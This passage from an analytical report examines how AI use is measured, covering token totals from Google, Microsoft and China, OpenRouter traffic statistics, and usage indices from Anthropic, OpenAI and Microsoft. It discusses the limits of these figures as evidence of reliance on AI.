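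Completed tasks would be the best unit for measuring use, since they correspond to the first two terms of the identity. But providers do not see where one task ends and the next begins. Even with full transcripts, Vartziotis and colleagues needed a rule to group 994 prompts into 752 tasks. Someone must also decide whether the model succeeded. Bai and colleagues could do this because their software problems came with automatic tests, which most office work lacks. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved.

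## Monthly and daily totals published by companies and governments

Google publishes the most detailed series of token totals. At its developer conference in May 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai said the company's models were processing over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion two years earlier. In *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) called tokens a "great proxy" for the scale of AI adoption.

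That total covers all of Google's products. Google also publishes the rate at which its API alone processes tokens. Google (2025) reported 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, and a year later Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported nearly 32 billion a minute. Google's *Q4 earnings call*, Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) and Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) give the rates in between.

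Microsoft's figure covers only its Foundry APIs, a service for developers. In April 2025 the company announced that these APIs had processed over 100 trillion tokens in the quarter, including 50 trillion in the latest month. Tunguz (2025), in *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*, quotes this announcement but wrongly converts it to 0.057 trillion a day, and so puts Google's volume at 574 times Microsoft's. Fifty trillion a month is about 1.7 trillion a day, which makes the ratio about 20. The table below leaves out OpenAI because Tunguz assumes its volume is 5 to 10 trillion a day and calls the numbers "Estimates from thin air!"

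ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, runs the Doubao models and chatbot. Doubao's volume was over 180 trillion tokens a day in the first half of 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) traces China's national count back to early 2024, and Cheng and Hu's *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (2026) reports the official figures for 2025 and March 2026. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) cites state media for the June 2026 figure.

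| Series | Date | Published figure | Trillions a day (30-day month) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2024 | 9.7 trillion a month | 0.3 | Pichai |
| | May 2025 | about 480 trillion a month | 16 | Pichai |
| | June 2025 | 980 trillion a month | 33 | The Decoder |
| | October 2025 | over 1.3 quadrillion a month | 43 | The Decoder |
| | May 2026 | over 3.2 quadrillion a month | 107 | Pichai |
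| Google, API only | October 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 10 | Google |
| | Fourth quarter of 2025 | over 10 billion a minute | 14 | Google |
| | First quarter of 2026 | over 16 billion a minute | 23 | Google |
| | May 2026 | about 19 billion a minute | 27 | Pichai |
| | July 2026 | about 22 billion a minute | 32 | Pichai |
| | October 2026 | nearly 32 billion a minute | 46 | Rijo |
| Microsoft, Foundry APIs | Announced April 2025 | 50 trillion a month | 1.7 | Tunguz |
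| ByteDance, Doubao | First half of 2026 | over 180 trillion a day | 180 | Beijing Municipal Government |
| China, national count | Early 2024 | about 100 billion a day | 0.1 | TechNode |
| | Start of 2025 | just over 1 trillion a day | 1 | Cheng and Hu |
| | End of 2025 | 100 trillion a day | 100 | Cheng and Hu |
| | March 2026 | 140 trillion a day | 140 | Cheng and Hu |
| | June 2026 | over 500 trillion a day | 500 | TechNode |

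### Who counts China's tokens

China's National Data Administration announces the official token count, often through its head, Liu Liehong. Liu has also promoted the token as a "settlement unit" between the suppliers and buyers of AI, according to *Token中文名定了* (2026) on the web portal NetEase.

At least some of the data come from an annual survey. The agency wrote the survey's rules, 国家数据局's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), and the National Bureau of Statistics approved them. The rules cite China's Statistics Law, which obliges companies to answer truthfully and completely. The survey for 2024 drew 14,400 valid responses from almost every industry and added questions on AI, according to the survey team's report, 全国数据资源统计调查工作组's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*. The report's next edition put the national total for 2025 at about 21,100 trillion tokens.

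But the agency must also have a source faster than an annual survey, perhaps direct reports from the largest providers, because Liu announced the March 2026 count before the month ended. Outsiders cannot check which companies the count includes. The Statistics Law forbids publishing survey data that would identify a single respondent, so a breakdown by company is unlikely.

The definition of a token also leaves unclear which tokens the totals include. *指数级增长 2025年我国词元调用量约21100万亿* (刘 and 刘, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster CCTV, describes a token as the smallest unit of information that a model splits data into. Under that definition, a provider could include or leave out cached context, requests from customers abroad and its own staff's use of its models.

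The total for 2025 does not fit the daily figures well. Officials called the rise from just over 1 trillion tokens a day to 100 trillion "exponential". Steady exponential growth between those two points would give a daily average, in trillions, of

(100 − 1) / ln(100) ≈ 21.5

The annual total averages 57.8 trillion tokens a day, more than the 50.5 trillion that linear growth would give. Either the daily count rose sharply early in 2025 and then grew more slowly, or the annual and daily figures cover different things. *2026年中国词元经济产业链全景分析报告* (2026), by the Chinese consultancy 艾媒咨询, estimates the 2025 total at 24,619 trillion, 17 percent higher than the official total.

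### The jump to 500 trillion

The June 2026 figure is less well sourced than the earlier ones. CCTV's finance channel reported it in late August without naming who had done the counting, in a text carried by the financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*). Two weeks later, the Communist Party's newspaper repeated it with no source beyond "data show" (人民日报, *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿*, 2026). In mid-November, CCTV's finance channel was still giving 500 trillion as the latest number, according to 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026).

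Other Chinese institutions kept using the March figure of 140 trillion tokens a day. The deputy head of a state research academy cited it in July. In November, organisers of the World Internet Conference presented a series that still ended at that figure, as 人民网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍* (2026) reported. However, the National Bureau of Statistics, 国家统计局 (2026), cited "several hundred trillion" tokens a day in July, which suggests the count had already risen well above 140 trillion.

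If the March and June figures use the same method, the count grew about 3.6-fold in three months, or 53 percent a month. The official figures imply a similar average during 2025, 47 percent a month, but growth was only 12 percent a month in the first quarter of 2026. Google's API rate, by comparison, rose by less than 40 percent in total between its first-quarter report and July.

Hardware data offer a partial check on the token totals. China's computing capacity for AI grew by 50.9 percent between the end of 2025 and June 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), while the token count grew fivefold, so each unit of capacity would have had to process 3.3 times as many tokens. Better software could explain part of this. 第一财经 describes a system called Mooncake that handles 75 percent more requests on the same machines. Agents could explain more, because rereading cached context adds many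 tokens but little computation. Electricity use by China's internet data services rose by over 40 percent in a year, according to 央视财经's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026), but the token count had been growing far faster since 2024. Neither the capacity data nor the electricity data rule out real growth of this size.

ByteDance's figure gives some reason to suspect a change in coverage. If Doubao averaged 180 trillion tokens a day from January to June, it exceeded the whole country's March count for much of that time. Drawing straight lines between the official figures gives a national average of about 220 trillion a day for the half-year. Doubao would have made up 82 percent of that, leaving very little for Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and everyone else. But if 180 trillion was the daily volume at the end of the period, Doubao's share was 36 percent and the figures are consistent.

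Token use in China almost certainly grew strongly that spring, but it is unknown how much of the 3.6-fold rise was growth. Until somebody publishes the method behind the June figure, it is best treated as a separate estimate.

### Tokens per person

Dividing by population, as Litowitz and colleagues did for mid-2024, produces large numbers:

Google, May 2026: 3.2 quadrillion / 30 days / 8.2 billion people ≈ 13,000 tokens per person per day

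China, June 2026: 500 trillion / 1.4 billion residents ≈ 357,000 tokens per resident per day

The Chinese figure for tokens per person is 27 times Google's partly because the two are calculated differently, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more people in China use AI than people elsewhere. The Google figure divides one company's tokens by the world's population, including over a billion people in China, where the government blocks Google's main services. The Chinese figure supposedly covers every provider in the country and divides their tokens among residents alone, even though customers abroad also use Chinese models. Comparing one company with another is fairer, and Doubao's 180 trillion tokens a day is about 1.7 times Google's daily average for May.

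Even that comparison is valid only if both companies count tokens the same way. In the previous section's 40-step bug fix, including cached context multiplied the count by about 17. If only one of two totals includes cached tokens, a 1.7-fold gap between them is uninformative, and much of the 27-fold gap could also be due to the difference in counting.

The per-person figures are also a poor measure of what a typical person does. At three-quarters of a word per token, 357,000 tokens a day would be about 268,000 English words, or roughly three novels, for every resident. Most of this text passes between machines. An Xiaopeng, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, said at a trade fair in August 2026 that agents' token consumption had overtaken people's in February, according to the newspaper 中国城市报 (2026).

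### The dispute over Google's total

In October 2025 The Decoder objected that Google's total mostly reflects computing effort, because newer models use many more tokens for each request. It also pointed out that growth had slowed since June. The total rose by a third between June and October 2025, but growth then sped up, and the total rose about 2.5-fold by May 2026. The objection about computing effort applies to this later increase too.

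A second criticism concerns Google's own products. In a personal blog post, *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*, O'Shei (2026) argues that when a cloud company is its own largest customer, its token figures reflect its product design as much as market demand. If Google adds AI-written summaries to more search results, its total rises even if people search as before.

O'Shei applies this argument to the API rate, claiming that much of it is traffic from Search and Google's office software. The post offers no evidence for that, and Google described the rate as "direct API use by our customers" in its reports up to the first quarter of 2026. The argument fits the overall total much better. In May 2026, the API rate of 19 billion tokens a minute came to about 820 trillion a month, or a quarter of the total. Google's own programmers used another 3 percent, at over 3 trillion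 tokens a day, up from half a trillion in March. If the total includes both, over 70 percent of it came from elsewhere, presumably mostly from Google's products.

Outside customers' use grew just as fast as the overall total, and Google's decisions about Search cannot explain that growth. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the API rate rose 2.7-fold and the overall total 2.5-fold. The number of very large customers also rose. In May, over 375 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the previous 12 months, and by July nearly 500 had. Pichai added that more than 2,000 enterprises had each used over 100 billion tokens.

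This is a better reply to O'Shei than to The Decoder, because relatively few people could use a trillion tokens in a year. The engineer in Vartziotis and colleagues' study used about 14 million a day, so roughly 200 engineers using that many every day would reach the threshold. As agents use more tokens per task, more companies will cross it even if they don't give their models more tasks.

The best evidence against The Decoder's view comes from Google's chatbot app, Gemini. Its daily requests grew more than sevenfold in the year to May 2026, about as much as Google's overall token total. Longer reasoning cannot have raised the number of requests, so this growth reflects greater use of the app. Monthly users rose from 400 million to over 900 million, so requests per user roughly tripled. Google gave no similar request figures in its speech for Search, where the objection about product design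 matters most.

Revenue is another check on token counts. Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* that public token trackers are biased upward and that analysts should also track demand in dollars. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue was 103 percent higher than a year earlier, while the API token rate had risen about 4.6-fold. The comparison is loose because cloud revenue includes storage and many other services, but it shows that customers' token volume can grow much faster than what they pay Google overall.

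### Answers nobody asked for

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026. Many of these users saw an AI's answer only because they searched for something. Whether this counts as reliance depends on what they did after seeing the answer.

An unrequested AI summary exposes people to AI, but they rely on it only if they act on it. Someone who looks up the maximum dose of a painkiller, reads the summary and takes two more tablets has relied on the model completely, perhaps without noticing that an AI wrote the answer. Another person might scroll past a summary that used just as many tokens and get a pharmacy's opening hours from its website, without relying on the model at all.

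This weakens one of the better arguments for reading token volume as reliance, which is that customers would stop paying for output they ignored. People who search pay nothing for AI Overviews and often didn't choose them, so they have nothing to cancel. Continued volume shows mainly that Google thinks the summaries are worth their cost, and O'Shei suggests that they protect its advertising business from competitors. It also shows that Google relies on its models to run Search, but not that 2.5 billion people rely on the summaries.

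Google offers some evidence about how people respond. Pichai says that people who use the AI features search more, and he said in July that those features send billions of clicks to websites every week. More searching may mean that people like the answers, or that the first answer didn't help. A click may come from someone checking the summary or from someone who ignored it. Neither searches nor clicks measure how many people read the summary, believed it and stopped there.

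AI Mode, a version of Google Search that works more like a chatbot, is a better indicator of deliberate use than AI Overviews because people have to choose it. It had over a billion monthly users by May 2026. Separate token totals for the two would show how much of Google's volume people had asked for, but not how much they acted on.

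## Statistics from platforms that route requests between models

OpenRouter's records cover hundreds of competing models, unlike the total a single company publishes. News outlets cite its weekly rankings as evidence of which models are leading the market, and economists treat its records as a sample of AI use worldwide.

### How OpenRouter works

A developer using OpenRouter sends every request to the same address and names the model that should answer. OpenRouter forwards the request to a company that hosts the model and returns the answer. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), customers pay the model developer's posted price per token plus a small fee, and they can switch models by changing one string of text in their software.

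For each request, OpenRouter logs the time, model, host, input and output tokens, cost and response speed. It also logs whether the user cancelled the request and whether the model called a tool. A single provider can record much the same about its own models, but when a customer's traffic stops, the provider can't tell whether the customer switched to a rival or stopped using AI. OpenRouter can see a customer switch to a rival's model as long as the customer stays on the platform.

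Many OpenRouter customers try several models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) found that the average account had used more than five, although 40 percent of accounts had used only one, and half of all accounts sent at least 93 percent of their tokens to a single model. The paper also reports that 70 percent of accounts used two or more providers. This is poor evidence that customers compare rival developers, because only 60 percent used two or more models, so at least a tenth of accounts must have used one model that OpenRouter sent to different hosts.

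### Growth of the platform

OpenRouter processed 2.2 trillion tokens in January 2025, 21 trillion in September 2025, 91 trillion in April 2026 and 483 trillion in the first 27 days of September 2026, according to Borri and colleagues' paper on agents. OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November 2026, up from about 7 trillion in the same week a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026).

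AI use as a whole has probably grown much more slowly than OpenRouter's volume. In the year to October 2026, OpenRouter's weekly volume rose roughly 30-fold, while the rate at which Google's API processes tokens rose 4.6-fold. Between December 2025 and June 2026, OpenRouter's monthly volume rose sevenfold, while China's national token count rose fivefold. Some of the difference must come from customers who already used AI and moved their traffic to OpenRouter. If a company switches from buying Claude directly from Anthropic to buying it through OpenRouter, OpenRouter's total rises without any increase in worldwide use.

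### The 100-trillion-token study

In December 2025, Aubakirova and Midha, with three co-authors from OpenRouter, published a study of more than 100 trillion tokens of the platform's traffic. The records covered billions of requests, and most of the analysis concerned the 13 months to November 2025. The researchers had no access to the text of prompts or answers, so they relied on OpenRouter's own labels to identify what people used the models for.

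OpenRouter labelled a random sample of about 0.25 percent of requests. A Google text classifier processed up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt and gave each topic it suggested a confidence score between 0 and 1. The study dropped topics that scored below 0.5 and grouped the rest into broad categories such as programming, translation and role-play. Role-play covered role-playing games, adult content and some other creative dialogue.

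OpenRouter labels prompts only from customers who agree to it in return for a discount, so firms with confidential material are probably underrepresented. Its classifier reads only the first thousand characters of a prompt, or about 250 tokens. Coding prompts routinely exceed 20,000 tokens, so it reads around 1 percent of the text. In an agent's request, the opening usually consists of the developer's standing instructions, which may identify the product more clearly than the task.

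Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Role-play made up about 52 percent of those tokens and programming 15 to 20 percent, so role-play on open-weight models alone was about a sixth of the platform's traffic. The authors present this as a correction to the view that people use language models mostly for work. Role-play also combines heavy use with little reliance, since most players of a fantasy game do not act on what the model writes, though some may depend on it for company.

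Across all models on OpenRouter, programming's share of tokens rose from 11 percent in early 2025 to over 50 percent in November. The starting figure is doubtful because OpenRouter only began labelling prompts consistently in May.

The study's closest measure of reliance is whether users stay with a model. About 40 percent of those who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it five months later, a much higher share than among people who started later. Some DeepSeek users left and then came back, perhaps after trying the alternatives. The study argues that early users stay because the model was the first to solve their problem, and that they then build their systems around it, which would be dependence. But when switching takes one line of code, staying may also mean that nobody has reconsidered the choice.

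These shares are out of date. The paper described the split between open-weight and closed models as having reached an equilibrium, with open-weight models at roughly 30 percent, but Tunguz's 2026 post *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* put the open-weight share at 69.1 percent of the tokens that could be assigned to either group.

Borri and colleagues report that programming made up 37 percent of labelled tokens in April 2026, ahead of technology at 26 percent and role-play in third place. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, whose data run to October 2026, puts programming's share at half. Yet coding made up only 33 percent of tokens in the June to October sample described earlier, which had a separate label for agent tasks. Some of the apparent change in how people use AI therefore comes from differences in labelling.

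Aubakirova and Midha acknowledge that they studied one platform over a limited period, and that they could not observe companies' internal systems or models that people run themselves. They inferred each user's location from the billing address, which can give the wrong location for a multinational company. They call their results "indicative behavioral patterns", but elsewhere they describe OpenRouter as "a representative lens" on the use of language models.

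### Who uses a router

OpenRouter's data exclude use of the ChatGPT and Gemini apps, companies' direct purchases from a model's developer or a cloud host, and models run on private machines. Michigan Public describes the platform's likely users as sophisticated, heavy users of AI who shop around to save money. More than 80 percent of the tokens in the 2025 study came from prompts in English.

A small group of OpenRouter's customers accounts for most of the tokens. Borri and colleagues found that half of all accounts had been active on three days or fewer. The median account had used about 289,000 tokens in its lifetime. The mean was 15.9 million, 55 times as high, even after they capped the most extreme values. The typical customer appears to be trying the service out, and the totals mostly reflect use by customers who run software on it all day.

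A platform that attracts bargain hunters will also overstate the popularity of cheap models. Open-weight models have a far larger share of OpenRouter's tokens than of its spending. Aubakirova and Midha nevertheless concluded that price had little effect on demand, because a model that cost 10 percent less than another was used only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more. But expensive models are often better, so customers may use them despite the price. Comparing different models can't show how use of a single model would change if its price fell.

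Free offers show the effect of price more clearly, and that effect seems large. One chart of programming use in the 2025 study excludes xAI because the company had given its model away for a time. For most of the study period, programming often made up over 80 percent of the tokens on xAI's models. In late November 2025, when some consumer apps offered an xAI model free, usage suddenly broadened to include more role-play and academic work. Dataconomy reports that giveaways through Cline, a tool for programmers, and a similar product raised the token volume of the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5.

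Free models still rank highly. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), with data through 9 September, lists free versions of two models in its top ten. They processed about 7 trillion of the top ten's 80 trillion tokens. Later that month an anonymous developer released a model called Space Bunny Alpha, which processed nearly 14 trillion tokens in less than a week, roughly a tenth of the platform's traffic. The software that sent those requests may well have needed a model, but it could hardly have depended on this particular one, which was not available the week before.

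A single application can also change how models rank. If a writing app with a million users switches its default model, one model's volume jumps and another's drops, although the users did not choose the change. If the app leaves OpenRouter to buy model access directly from a developer, the platform's total falls even though people use AI as much as before.

Rankings swing widely from week to week. Tencent's Hy4 Preview ranked first in early September 2026 with 19.7 trillion tokens, after a rise of 147 percent. By late September it had fallen to 9.6 trillion, according to *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (陈, 2026). Readers cannot tell from the public rankings whether thousands of developers changed their minds, a promotion ended, or a few large applications switched to other models.

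陈's title translates as "Chinese models lead in worldwide weekly AI use", which is more than the data can support. Yicai Global warns that OpenRouter's figures are not global market shares. Yicai Global's comparison of 111 trillion tokens for Chinese models with 19 trillion for American ones appears to cover only the nine most-used models. Those models account for 130 trillion of the week's 210 trillion tokens, so the comparison omits 38 percent of the traffic. OpenRouter says that its rankings do not describe the whole market and leave out requests customers keep private.

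### OpenRouter's share of world use

The often-repeated estimate that OpenRouter handles 2 percent of the world's tokens is probably too high for the period it describes. Borri and colleagues derive it in a footnote, starting with the 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month that Google announced in May 2026 and allowing for the other major providers to reach a world total of 5 to 7 quadrillion. OpenRouter was then processing about 100 trillion a month, or 1.4 to 2 percent of that total.

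Published figures for Google and China alone come to more. If April's 91 trillion tokens were 2 percent of world use, the world total would be

91 trillion / 0.02 ≈ 4.6 quadrillion a month

China's official count for March was 140 trillion a day, so the two published figures add up to

3.2 quadrillion + 30 × 140 trillion = 7.4 quadrillion a month

By these numbers, OpenRouter's share was at most 1.2 percent, and including tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft would lower it further. The figures come from three different months, but that can't explain the gap between this share and the 2 percent estimate. For that estimate to hold in April, Google would have had to process less than 0.4 quadrillion tokens that month, about a ninth of the total it announced in May.

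Different counting rules are a more serious problem. OpenRouter's total includes cached context, which had grown to roughly two-fifths to half of its tokens by April. If Google or China leaves cached context out, OpenRouter's share would be even smaller when counted the same way. But the 2 percent estimate might still be right if China's count were far too high.

OpenRouter's share has also changed since April. Its September traffic, scaled up to a full month, was about 537 trillion tokens. That is 3 percent of the sum of China's June count and Google's May total, both out of date by then. Borri and colleagues still put the share at 2 percent in November.

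OpenRouter's data would not be representative even if its share of AI use were known precisely, because its customers choose to use it, partly out of interest in low prices. An opinion poll covers a smaller share of an electorate than OpenRouter does of AI use, but the poll works because the pollster selects voters at random. More traffic from the same kind of customer does not correct OpenRouter's selection bias. The data are much better suited to questions about those customers, such as how quickly developers adopt a new model.

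### Token growth and share prices

Economists have nevertheless used OpenRouter to study the whole economy. The stock-market study mentioned at the start, by Borri and colleagues, treats changes in the platform's traffic as a signal of changes in AI use everywhere. To build its "AI factor", it puts the weekly growth of tokens, spending and active users on a common scale, by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation, and then combines them:

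AI factor = 0.665 × token growth + 0.559 × spending growth + 0.496 × user growth

The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination that captures the most variation in the three series, in this case 56.5 percent.

The next step measures how each company's share price moves with the factor. For every US company in the sample, the authors fit this equation to the previous 13 weeks:

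company's return = a + β × AI factor + b × market return + error

Both returns are net of the risk-free interest rate. A company with a high β tends to beat the market in weeks when AI use grows unusually fast. For each week, the paper sorts about 3,400 companies into five equal groups by β and records how each group performs the following week.

Over 108 weeks from March 2024 to March 2026, the group with the highest β outperformed the lowest by an average of 0.60 percentage points a week. Michigan Public reported the gap as 0.64 points. The 0.60-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 0.97. It also depends on large companies. When every company counts equally, the gap shrinks to 0.29 points and is only marginally significant.

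A company's β reflects what investors think more AI use will do to the company's value, and they may be wrong. The method does not measure whether the company itself uses AI. Western Digital, which makes data storage, has one of the higher βs, presumably because AI data centres buy its products. An insurer could process every claim with a language model and still have a β of zero if investors did not expect AI growth to affect its profits.

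The return gap is even less direct evidence of reliance, because neither of the paper's two explanations for it requires anyone to have become more reliant on AI. The first is that companies with a high β earned higher returns as compensation for extra risk, which should be the only reason for the gap if investors had priced the effects of AI correctly from the start. The second is that AI kept progressing faster than investors expected, so they repeatedly raised their estimates for the same companies. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since the gap falls to 0.34 points without the weeks in which a leading developer released a major model.

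The factor also tracks growth in use rather than the level of use. If every hospital and bank came to depend on AI and then used the same amount each week, token growth would be zero and the factor would indicate a bad week for AI, while a free promotion on OpenRouter could raise it.

The results for different kinds of traffic suggest that investors respond to something other than sheer volume. The gap is 0.52 points when the authors build the factor from closed models and 0.23 when they use open-weight ones. With agentic tokens alone it is 0.02 points, indistinguishable from zero, although these made up about half of OpenRouter's traffic by the end of the sample. (In their later paper, exposure to agentic tokens does predict slower growth in job postings.)

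## Economic indices built from usage records

OpenRouter labels a prompt from its first thousand characters, but companies with their own chatbots have whole conversations to analyze. Since early 2025, Anthropic has used such conversations to build its Economic Index, a series of statistics on the kinds of work people do with its Claude models. OpenAI and Microsoft have published comparable studies of the AI products they sell to employers. Unlike token totals, these studies provide evidence of what people use AI for.

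### How Anthropic builds its index

Each edition of the index starts with a random sample. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) drew a million conversations from the Free, Pro and Max plans of its chatbot and a million records from its API, all from about a week in November 2025. Anthropic (2025) had added API traffic to the index in September 2025. Each API record is a single request and its reply, because nothing in the data links one request to the next.

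Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), a tool through which Claude, rather than Anthropic's researchers, reads the conversations. Researchers write a fixed list of questions, such as what task the user is working on, and Claude answers every question for each conversation. The tool tallies the multiple-choice and numerical answers. It groups open-ended answers by similarity, and Claude writes a short description of each group. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and researchers see only descriptions and counts.

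Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to tasks in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks. It can then compare how people use Claude with what Americans do at work, and look up what the work usually pays. The most common task in November 2025 was modifying software to correct errors, at 6 percent of chatbot conversations.

Claude also sorts conversations into five patterns of collaboration. Anthropic counts two as automation: "directive", where the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, and "feedback loop", where the user also tells Claude what to fix. In the other three, which it calls augmentation, the user learns about a subject, works on a task with Claude, or asks Claude to check their work.

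In January 2026 Anthropic added nine more questions, covering the task's complexity, the skill involved, its purpose, how much autonomy Claude had and whether it succeeded. The June 2026 edition added more than 30 types of output, such as explanations, documents and apps, and replaced the one-week samples with small daily samples.

Suppose a property manager asks Claude to draft a reply to a tenant whose boiler has broken, tells it to sound friendlier, and copies the result. Claude might answer the questions like this:

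| Question | Possible answer | Part of the index since |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational task | Dealing with tenants' complaints | 2025 |
| Pattern of collaboration | Feedback loop (automation) | 2025 |
| Complexity | One task, 20 minutes without AI, 5 with it | January 2026 |
| Skill | She could have done it alone; 9 years of schooling to understand her request, 10 for the reply | January 2026 |
| Purpose | Work | January 2026 |
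| Autonomy, from 1 to 5 | 2 | January 2026 |
| Success | Yes | January 2026 |
| Type of output | Email | June 2026 |

Whether a conversation is labeled automation depends on small details. If a user rewrites a paragraph herself and asks Claude to polish it, Claude might classify the conversation as augmentation. Two requests made in one conversation would become two separate records if her company's software sent them through the API.

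The table doesn't show whether she sent the email. "Success" is Claude's own judgement that it did what she asked. Every answer would be the same if she had then deleted the draft and phoned the tenant, so even this detailed record is stronger evidence of use than of reliance.

### What a share can show

The index covers Claude's apps and API traffic sent directly to Anthropic, but not traffic through cloud resellers. The November 2025 chatbot sample also left out the Team and Enterprise plans that companies buy for their staff.

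Anthropic publishes each use's share of conversations but not the total number of conversations, so a use can grow even as its share falls. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of chatbot conversations between November 2025 and February 2026. If total conversations grew by 58 percent in that period, the number about coursework stayed about the same, and if they grew faster, it rose. Anthropic attributes the drop partly to winter holidays and says that new sign-ups had brought in more casual users.

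Shares can also change when people do the same work through a different product. The ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 percent of chatbot conversations over the same period, partly because programmers were moving to Claude Code, whose traffic appears in the API sample. Claude Code splits a coding job into many smaller requests, and the index labels each as a separate task, so a job that moves from the chatbot to Claude Code is counted many times in the API sample.

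Anthropic compares countries with another ratio of shares:

usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of working-age population

Denmark scored 2.1 in the January edition, which means Danes used Claude about twice as much as expected from the country's population alone. If everyone in the world doubled their use, every country's score would stay the same. Denmark's score could fall while Danes used Claude more, if use grew faster in other countries. People in a country with a low score may just prefer another company's chatbot.

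Daily sampling reduces the risk of relying on an atypical week. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Publication is slower, however. In mid-November, Anthropic's public dashboard still listed 26 June as its last update.

The June edition also compares tokens with the value of the work, measured by the wage of the occupation that normally does it. Conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks, and marketing managers earn about twice as much. But conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. A question about whether two drugs are safe together, for example, may take only one sentence to answer. Tokens therefore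 follow wages only loosely, and wages are a rough guide to how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### ChatGPT inside companies

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied ChatGPT Enterprise, a centrally managed workspace that OpenAI sells to organisations. To measure growth, they collected weekly data on organisations that adopted it between January 2024 and March 2026. They also had job titles for 1,764 of these organisations, and they analysed 17.4 million messages sent six months after adoption. An automated classifier sorted 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations into 60 kinds of task. The researchers separately matched accounts to the finances of 417 US public companies.

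Output tokens rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among organisations that had already adopted the product by June. For every token generated in June, about seven were generated in March, roughly four for existing customers and three for new ones. Existing customers therefore accounted for about half of the increase.

The fourfold rise is better evidence of growing reliance than a provider's overall total, because new customers cannot have caused it. But it still combines more employees using ChatGPT, more messages from each of them and longer answers. Growth also sped up for old and new customers at the same time in early 2026, which suggests a change in ChatGPT or in something else that affected all of them. The cause could be longer answers or reasoning, or a model that people found more useful. Coding agents explain little of the rise, since ChatGPT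 and similar tools produced most of the tokens.

Chatterji and colleagues warn against treating message volume as a complete measure of economic importance. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while executives sent fewer.

The study leaves out other companies' AI, tools built on OpenAI's API and employees' personal accounts. It reports growth relative to June 2025 but not the number of tokens, so outsiders cannot compare its figures with Google's totals or work out how much a typical firm uses. The firms are also unusually large. The median public company that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the others.

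### Microsoft's figures for Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026), a promotional post from July, reported more than 30 million paid seats and a near doubling of conversations per user in a year. Conversations per user is closest to tasks per user in the earlier breakdown of token volume into users, tasks per user and tokens per task. It leaves out new users and longer answers, so it should grow much more slowly than OpenAI's token count even if the two products are spreading equally fast.

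Microsoft also uses a low threshold for counting an AI agent as "active". Within 28 days, someone must have used it on at least one day, or it must have completed one run on its own. An agent that an employee tried once therefore counts the same as one that processes every invoice. The post also says that average weekly engagement with Copilot is on par with Outlook and Teams, but it cites only an earnings call and does not define engagement.

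Growth rates reported without user totals can also mislead readers about scale. In January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive said daily users of the Copilot app had nearly tripled in a year. Weeks later, the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that the app had about 6 million daily users, compared with 440 million for ChatGPT, according to UC Today's *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* (2026).

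*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a more careful analysis by Microsoft researchers of Copilot's chat function. They used an OpenAI model to classify about 5.5 million sessions without any person seeing them. The data exclude schools and universities, customers whose data must stay in the EU, and features outside the chat window, such as email thread summaries in Outlook.

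An estimated 82 to 89 percent of Copilot chat is for work, compared with an earlier estimate of 27 percent for ChatGPT. In Anthropic's November 2025 sample, 46 percent of chatbot conversations were for work. The measured share of AI use that is for work therefore depends heavily on the company, and economists can't average the three figures without knowing each company's volume.

Counts and colleagues match conversations to O*NET activities, as Anthropic does, but they classify what the user wants separately from what Copilot does. For example, someone may want to prepare a budget while Copilot only explains a formula. On average, they found 1.7 activities per conversation on the user's side and 3.3 on Copilot's, so counting only Copilot's side would give about twice as many activities as counting only the user's.

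### Comparing logs with surveys

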